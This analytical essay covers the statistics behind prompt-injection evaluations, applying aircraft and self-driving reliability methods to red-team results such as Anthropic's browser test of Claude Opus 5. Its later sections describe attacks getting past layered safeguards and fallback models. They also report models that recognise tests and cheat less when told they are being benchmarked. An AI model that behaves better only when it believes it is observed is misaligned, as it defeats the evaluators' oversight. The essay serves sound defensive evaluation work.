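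The assumptions can still be wrong. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. When an assumption fails, the success probability may jump from almost 0 to almost 1. Even a one in a million chance of that happening to a particular cipher would matter far more than the 2⁻¹²⁸, which applies only if the assumption holds.

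Statistical tests cannot replace either the proof or the years of attack. The output of a good cipher looks random, and standard tests check it for patterns such as too many ones. A cipher that fails them has a flaw, but passing them proves little. Encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES and a published key produces output that passes the usual tests, yet anyone with the key can predict every bit. The Mersenne Twister, a random number generator common in simulation software, also passes most of them, but anyone who sees 624 of its outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones. A test suite is like a fixed set of attacks, and a cipher also has to withstand any others an attacker might choose.

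### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced a similar gap when they began using software to control aircraft. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the best-known requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement is not excessive.

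Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of the system would wait about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and these systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

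They also considered running the tests faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 1.3 years. Flight-control software gains nothing from this because it already takes in at least ten inputs a second. An email assistant is closer to the system with one input a day, but testing it this way would need about 400 million realistic emails, and a faster computer does not help testers predict what attackers will write.

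Another possibility was to fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures predicts that the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs. But even if that trend held, the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

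Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees no failure in t hours, there is an even chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing. Such an observer would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or 114,000 years, to have even odds that the system will survive another billion. In one of their examples, an observer must start out 46% confident that the system will last a million hours for a thousand hours of failure-free testing to raise that confidence to 50%.

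A developer's past success is limited evidence that its next project will be reliable enough. If a method of building software has met the requirement on all ten projects so far, Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will fall short. Highly reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But people learned this by observing large numbers of switches in service, not from tests before installation.

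The committee that wrote the aviation guidelines tried to develop numerical requirements for software errors, but judged the available methods too unreliable and relied on good development practice instead. Under British nuclear industry guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate also had to have separate protection.

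By the time Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts were now about whether the test program and the method of judging its results could be trusted. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a planned British reactor was required to fail on no more than 1 in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed at an earlier plant.

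### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a less demanding target, but it is still hard to verify by testing. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure formula and found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

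Measuring the rate takes far longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 to within 20%, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no higher than for human drivers.

A commercial service can eventually cover such distances. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by that June. This is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation, but only the distance is comparable. The calculation also requires zero deaths and a constant failure rate, whereas developers keep changing their software. The cars also drove these miles while carrying passengers, so the miles could not have served as proof of safety before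 the service opened.

### Combining a clean test with prior evidence

Engineers often know something useful about a design before they test it, but they can't justify assigning a plausibility to every possible failure probability, as a full Bayesian analysis requires. They may be able to defend only one statement, such as being 90% confident that the failure probability is below 0.001 (an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, 2018).

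Conservative Bayesian inference uses only such partial statements. The analyst takes every prior that fits the evidence, updates each one on the test results, and reports the worst answer (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025). *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out a simple case in which the evidence is one expert's judgement.

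Suppose an engineer believes with probability θ that a device has no design faults and never fails. Littlewood and Strigini regard good development practice as evidence for this kind of claim, rather than for any particular failure rate. The engineer wants to be 95% sure that the failure probability is no higher than a target t. The remaining belief, 1 − θ, could be spread over any failure probabilities. In the worst case, all of it lies just above t, because a device with a higher failure probability would be less likely to pass the test. After n attempts without a failure, the probability that the device misses the target is then

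(1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ]

Setting this to 5% gives, for small t,

n ≈ (1/t) × ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)

| Prior belief that the device never fails | Clean attempts needed | For a target of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1/t | 5,100 |
| 50% | 2.9/t | 2,900 |
| 90% | 0.75/t | 750 |
| 95% | None | None |

With a prior belief of 50%, the engineer needs about as many attempts as under the rule of three, and with 90%, a quarter as many. At 90%, the formula gives about 69 million miles for the death rate of human drivers, instead of 275 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the same two figures.

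That study also considered a much longer test in which 43 people had died. Under its assumptions, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the same approach to tests whose results may depend on each other.

The weaker statement, 90% confidence that the probability is below 0.001, would not support a claim of 1 in a million after any number of failed attacks. A prior can satisfy that statement while giving zero weight to probabilities below 1 in a million, and updating cannot raise a weight of zero. Claiming a very small probability therefore requires prior evidence about probabilities that small.

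*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) describes substantial advantages to using prior knowledge when a vehicle's design supports strong expectations of safety before it goes on the road. It is hard to think of evidence that would make someone 90% confident that no prompt injection works on a given language model. That confidence is more plausible for a short program that blocks all email to outside addresses, since engineers can read every line of it. Even with 90% prior confidence, a target of 2⁻⁴⁰ would take about 8 × 10¹¹ attempts without a success. The length of a test limits how much evidence it can provide, so the remaining evidence has to come from the design.

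### Multiplying the failure rates of two defences

Developers can also try to reach a very low attack success rate by combining defences. Suppose 1% of injections get past a model and 1% get past a separate filter. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 0.01% get past both. Two clean tests of 300 attempts each, one for each layer, would then seem to provide the same evidence as a single clean test of 30,000 attempts.

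The multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently, so that an injection that fools the model is as likely as any other to get past the filter. In general, the combined rate is 1% multiplied by the filter's failure rate on the injections that fooled the model. It can range from zero, if the filter stops all of those injections, to 1%, if the filter misses them all and so adds no protection.

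Layers can fail together even if their designers never spoke to each other. Littlewood and Strigini describe how this happens with two versions of a program. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, and the other version is more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to attacks. In each row below, every layer lets through 1% of attacks on average, and for any given attack the two layers fail independently:

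| Chance of an attack getting past each layer | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 1% for every attack | 0.01% |
| 10% for one attack in ten, zero for the rest | 0.1% |
| 100% for one attack in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% |

The share of attacks that gets past both layers equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance in that rate between attacks, so any variation in difficulty makes the share higher than the product of the layers' average rates. The share falls below that product only if attacks that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other, which a developer can aim for but should not assume.

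Aircraft engineers had hoped to use multiplication this way. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the computer would use the majority output. Butler and Finelli work through an example with three versions, each of which fails on one input in a million. If failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input a second, the system fails about once in 10⁸ hours. Without the assumption of independence, the failure probability for one hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

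Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the experimenters ran it on a million inputs. The versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

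Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which using several versions still increased reliability, though by much less than if the versions had failed independently. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea has recently become popular again because language models have made extra versions easy to write. But versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

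Knight and Leveson could detect the dependence because their programs failed often enough. Butler and Finelli show that a test of very reliable systems may be too short to reveal it. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of several hundred or more.

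Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the system's two layers of defence fail independently. The card's computer-use test with extended reasoning off is a reason for caution about this claim. The extra safeguards may stop many attacks, but in that test they made no visible difference to the few that the model failed to resist, which are the ones an adaptive attacker would search for.

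Testers can avoid the assumption by trying the filter on the injections that have already fooled the model, which is multilevel splitting with two stages. Suppose 20 out of 2,000 injections fool the model and the filter stops all 20. The 95% upper limit on the filter's failure rate for such injections is 14%, so the combined rate could be as high as about 0.14%. This is hardly better than the 0.15% limit from applying the rule of three to 2,000 failed attacks on the whole system. To support a limit of 0.01%, the testers would need about 300 injections that fool the model, and finding them would take about 30,000 attempts.

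## What a prompt-injection evaluation can claim

A developer reports that no attack on its system succeeded, and readers conclude that the system is secure. The conclusion follows only if five premises hold:

1. The attempts were independent, or the analysis allows for the dependence between them.
2. The judge detected every successful attack.
3. The attacks represent what real attackers will do.
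4. The system in use is the same as the one the testers attacked.
5. The upper bound on the success probability is small enough for the number of attacks the system will face.

Anthropic's July 2026 browser test of Claude Opus 5 is a good case to apply them to, because no attacks succeeded and a news headline suggested that prompt injection might be solved.

### No successes in 129 environments

Anthropic ran the model in Claude Cowork, one of its products that can operate a web browser. Each of the 129 environments contained an injection that the model would meet in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and Anthropic picked environments in which the model always saw the attack. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had reached its goal. Professional red-teamers made ten attempts per environment. The table gives the number of environments in which at least one attempt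 succeeded, with extended reasoning on:

| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0 |

The Decoder's news report, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is more careful than its title. It explains that the zero result holds only with auto mode on, and that Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 with auto mode off.

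The title also credits the wrong component. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 environments without auto mode and in none with it, so auto mode can reduce the count to zero even for a model that is easy to hijack. With auto mode on, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 differ by one environment out of 129, too little to show that the newer model made any difference. If the program graded it correctly, the single success against Opus 4.8 proves that an attack can get past auto mode.

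### Independence and detection

The attempts were not independent. Without safeguards, Opus 5's roughly 48 failures all came from 11 environments. The upper limit after zero successes therefore depends on whether the unit is an attempt or an environment. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent gives a limit of 0.23% per attempt. Treating each environment as one random draw gives the 2.3% limit on the share of similar environments that these red-teamers would break. If about 44% of attempts succeeded in each of those breakable environments, the average for the 11, the limit per attempt would be about 1%.

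Even the 2.3% limit assumes that the environments are independent. If the 129 environments were variations on 40 designs, and attacks had the same outcome on every variation of a design, the limit would be 7.2%. Only adding environments by different designers would lower it.

Anthropic's test, unlike many others, has evidence that its checkers can detect successful attacks. The same checkers that found no successes with auto mode on had recorded successes in 81 environments against unprotected Opus 4.8. In at least those environments, the injection reached the model and the checker could recognise a success. At most 48 environments lack such evidence from any model. If the checkers in all 48 were broken, the finding of zero successes would cover only the other 81, and the upper limit would rise to 3.6%. Reading some of the transcripts graded as failures would show whether the checkers missed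 attacks that took an unexpected route.

### Whether the attacks represent real ones

In some ways the test was harsher than ordinary browsing. The model saw every attack, whereas in real use it may never open the page or scroll to the injection. Professional red-teamers also probably write better attacks than most criminals. But a determined attacker can make more than ten attempts, and Anthropic does not report whether the red-teamers could practise against auto mode itself or had prepared their attacks on unprotected models.

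The answer matters because auto mode also had a clean test in Claude Code, and Rehberger's attack then worked against it in most runs.

Developers can support this premise by inviting outsiders to attack the model and by varying the context in which an attack appears. For earlier models, Anthropic ran a live bug bounty in which participants attacked the latest model directly, but it was still setting one up when it released Opus 5. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that first optimises an injection to be as strong as possible and then tries it on many different conversation histories. The attacker does not know what the user has told the system, so the injection has to extract sensitive information from whatever conversation it appears in. Google optimises the injection because weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible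 a system is.

The premise that real attackers are no stronger than those in the test usually fails. In nearly every test, the attempts also aren't independent, but the analyst can correct for that by counting environments instead of attempts and accepting a wider limit. No formula can turn a result for the tested attackers into a limit for stronger ones. Stronger attackers broke most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined and a third of the DeepMind scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon.

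### Whether the tested system is the one in use

Claude Cowork always runs with probes, the part of auto mode that scans incoming material, but some users run it without the classifier that blocks actions. The zero does not apply to those users, because Anthropic published browser results with no safeguards and with full auto mode, but not with probes alone. The coding test gives some idea of what probes do alone. With probes, the number of scenarios that the automated attacker Shade broke fell from 13 to 4 out of 40 for Opus 5. For Mythos 5 it rose from 8 to 11, presumably by chance.

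The model can also change in the middle of a task. Some of Anthropic's safety classifiers send a request to an older model when they detect possible misuse. For Opus 5, the older model is Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded against it in 81 of the 129 environments when it was unprotected. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Claude Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Fable 5.1 also has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and differs only in its safeguards. A model's name is therefore not enough to identify the system that a result describes.

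A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses audits in which Anthropic looked for signs of this inside the model. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and this shaped a substantive choice. For Opus 5 the share was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

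One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to do so. With one added sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and neither study involved prompt injection. But suppose Opus 5 identified half of the 129 environments as tests and resisted the attacks there only for that reason. Then only the other half would be informative, and the limit would be about 4.5%.

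Developers could check for this by planting harmless injections in copies of real sessions and comparing the results with those from purpose-built environments.

### What a rate means at scale

Whether an upper limit on the probability of attack success is small enough depends on how often the system is attacked. If an attack has a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding each time an AI agent reads one, and a service's agents read a million attacks a day, the expected number of successes is 500 a day. A 1 in 2,000 chance is roughly the upper limit that the hackmyclaw challenge supported. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports about the same success rate for direct attacks (those in which the user is the attacker) by OpenAI's automated red-teamer on GPT-5.6 Sol.

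| Success probability per exposure | One company, 100 exposures a year | Large service, 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.3 a year | 23,000 a day |
| 0.23% | 1 every 4 years | 2,300 a day |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 every 20 years | 500 a day |
| 1 in a million | 1 every 10,000 years | 1 a day |

The top two rows are the cautious and optimistic limits on the success probability per attempt from the browser test. The true probability could be far lower, so these limits are not forecasts. But the test cannot rule out thousands of successes a day at that volume. Ruling out more than one a day would require about three million independent attempts without a success.

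A customer and a developer can reasonably react differently to the same attack success rate. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a customer with 100 hostile exposures a year might expect to go 20 years without an incident, while a developer with 10,000 such customers should expect 500 incidents a year.

Clustering doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it does change how they are spread over time. Suppose attackers publish 100 malicious pages a day, 10,000 agents read each page, and 1 page in 2,000 works on every agent that reads it. That still averages 500 successes a day, but on about 19 days out of 20 no attack succeeds, and on the other day 10,000 agents are hijacked. A developer would learn very little about the service's risk from a week without a successful attack.

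Test rates also don't translate directly into incidents. OpenAI's indirect attacks, which are hidden in emails, web pages and other material the model reads, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time. TechRepublic points out that this is a rate in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. At a million exposures a day, it would mean 37,700 hijacked agents, but only if ordinary attackers were as good as OpenAI's and no other defence stopped them.

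### A headline the data support

In the browser test, Anthropic's professional red-teamers made ten attempts in each of 129 environments and found no attack that worked against Opus 5 with auto mode on. If the environments are like random draws from some wider population, we can say with 95% confidence that the same attackers would break at most 2.3% of that population. Without safeguards, they broke Opus 5 in 11 environments, down from 81 for Opus 4.8, which is a large improvement in the model itself.

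A headline for this result could read "Claude Opus 5 with full safeguards blocks every attack in a 129-scenario browser test". A line underneath could add that up to 2.3% of similar scenarios might still be vulnerable to the same attackers, and that the test puts no upper limit on that share for better attackers. Calling prompt injection "solved" would be a claim about all attackers, which no number of test environments can support.

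### Four claims, from easiest to hardest

The least demanding claim is that a vulnerability exists. The AI Now Institute, for example, claimed that instructions planted in third-party material can hijack an AI agent checking whether that material is safe, so the check exposes the user to the danger it was meant to find. Such a claim needs one genuine success, reported with the exact input, the system version and a log of what the system did, so that someone else can repeat it. The sample does not have to be random or representative. The report should also give the number of runs it took to get the success, since the same attack may work on one run and fail on the next.

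An evaluation can show that one system resists a given set of attacks better than another only if it uses the same attacks, number of attempts and judge for both. Errors that affect both systems equally then matter less. Opus 5 failed in 11 of 129 environments and Opus 4.8 failed in 81 of the same 129, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The comparison with Sonnet 5 is less clear. Sonnet 5 failed in 0.93% of attempts and Opus 5 in 3.70%, but they failed in similar numbers of environments, 9 and 11. An attacker with one try would have done better against Opus 5, while an attacker with ten would have done about equally well against either.

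Such a claim also holds only for the attacks tested. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models 20.0% of the time for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. OpenAI's indirect tests reversed the order, with average rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. OpenAI's gaps are small and could be noise, but a buyer who saw only one test would choose a different model depending on which it was. Comparisons between companies have a further problem, because Gray Swan tested Claude models without extra safeguards, while other companies' public services may have included some. Anthropic's statement in September that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on Gray Swan's benchmark avoids that problem, since it compares the company's own models on one named test.

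It is harder to show that the success rate under stated conditions is below a bound, such as attacks succeeding in 2.3% of environments within ten attempts. Errors no longer cancel, so the tester has to justify which units are treated as independent, measure the judge's error rates, describe how the scenarios and attacks were chosen, and fix a stopping rule in advance.

The claim most useful to a defender, and the hardest to support, is that a given attacker needed a given amount of effort to succeed. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against a Claude model released in February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. So even with safeguards, this attacker typically needed fewer than 200 attempts. For Opus 5 with auto mode in the browser, the evidence shows only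 that ten attempts were not enough.

A claim about how much effort an attack takes needs a record of every query, the attacker's access and the cost, including for campaigns that failed. If three attackers out of ten succeed after 50 queries each and the other seven give up after 320, reporting an average of 50 would make the system look much easier to break than it was. Even a complete record is weak evidence about the next attacker, who may need less effort because they are more skilled or can copy the attack that worked.

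### How far to rely on measured rates

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) still held that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

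A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the research behind the impossibility claim concerned jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. Whoever is right, the two halves of Schneier's view are compatible. General impossibility would mean that there is always some attack that works, but that attack could still be hard to find. A fall from 81 broken environments to 11 is evidence that finding one has become harder.

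Developers also use the rates to make decisions. This is well justified when they are choosing between two options measured on the same test, such as whether to ship a safeguard or release a new version. Measurement can also reveal regressions that nobody would notice from anecdotes. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic disclosed one in its system card when Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on the coding test. Companies that buy AI products want to use the figures too, and VentureBeat describes published success rates as something security leaders can finally base purchases on. That is reasonable for choosing between products if the buyer's tasks resemble the test, but riskier for deciding whether any product is safe enough. Anthropic wrote of an earlier browser test that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk and that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

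Willison's advice not to deploy a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage concerns this second kind of decision. Suppose a company has 100 hostile exposures a year and believes each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. If each success costs $20 to fix, the expected loss is $1 a year, and an estimate that is ten times too low hardly matters. If a success could destroy records worth $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, or $500,000 if the estimate is ten times too low. A rate from red-teaming could easily be wrong by that much once an attacker has practised on the system. Removing the agent's power to delete the records protects the company whatever the rate is. Willison's argument is stronger where damage is permanent, and the developers' argument is stronger for most of their choices between versions.

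### What a report should state

Reports vary too much for readers to make these judgements unaided. VentureBeat sets a robustness score of 0.963 from another developer beside the 31.5% success rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser, and explains that the two do not belong on one scoreboard. The first measures resistance to known attacks in one kind of use, and the second is a rate per attempt for an attacker who adapted. For Gemini 3, Google described stronger resistance without giving a number. A report that lets readers check the five premises would state:

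- The system, including the model version, the safeguards, any fallback model and the date. Later corrections belong here as well. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on a health benchmark because of a misconfigured test.
- Each configuration that customers actually use, with its own result.
- The scenarios and attacker goals, how the testers chose them, and whether the developer used any of them in training.
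- The attackers, what they knew about the defence, how many tries they had, and whether they could adapt to this particular system.
- The success criterion, and how often the judge misses successes and raises false alarms on attacks like those in the test.
- The number of attempts and successes in each scenario, as counts and not only percentages.
- An interval, with its method, its confidence level, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and the unit it treats as independent. Some papers already do much of this. Kaur gives exact Clopper–Pearson intervals, and Chen and colleagues print a Wilson interval, which is approximate, next to their zero.
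- When the testers planned to stop, and whether anyone fixed the system or restarted the count along the way.
- The number of hostile exposures the developer expects, and the worst thing a successful attack could do.
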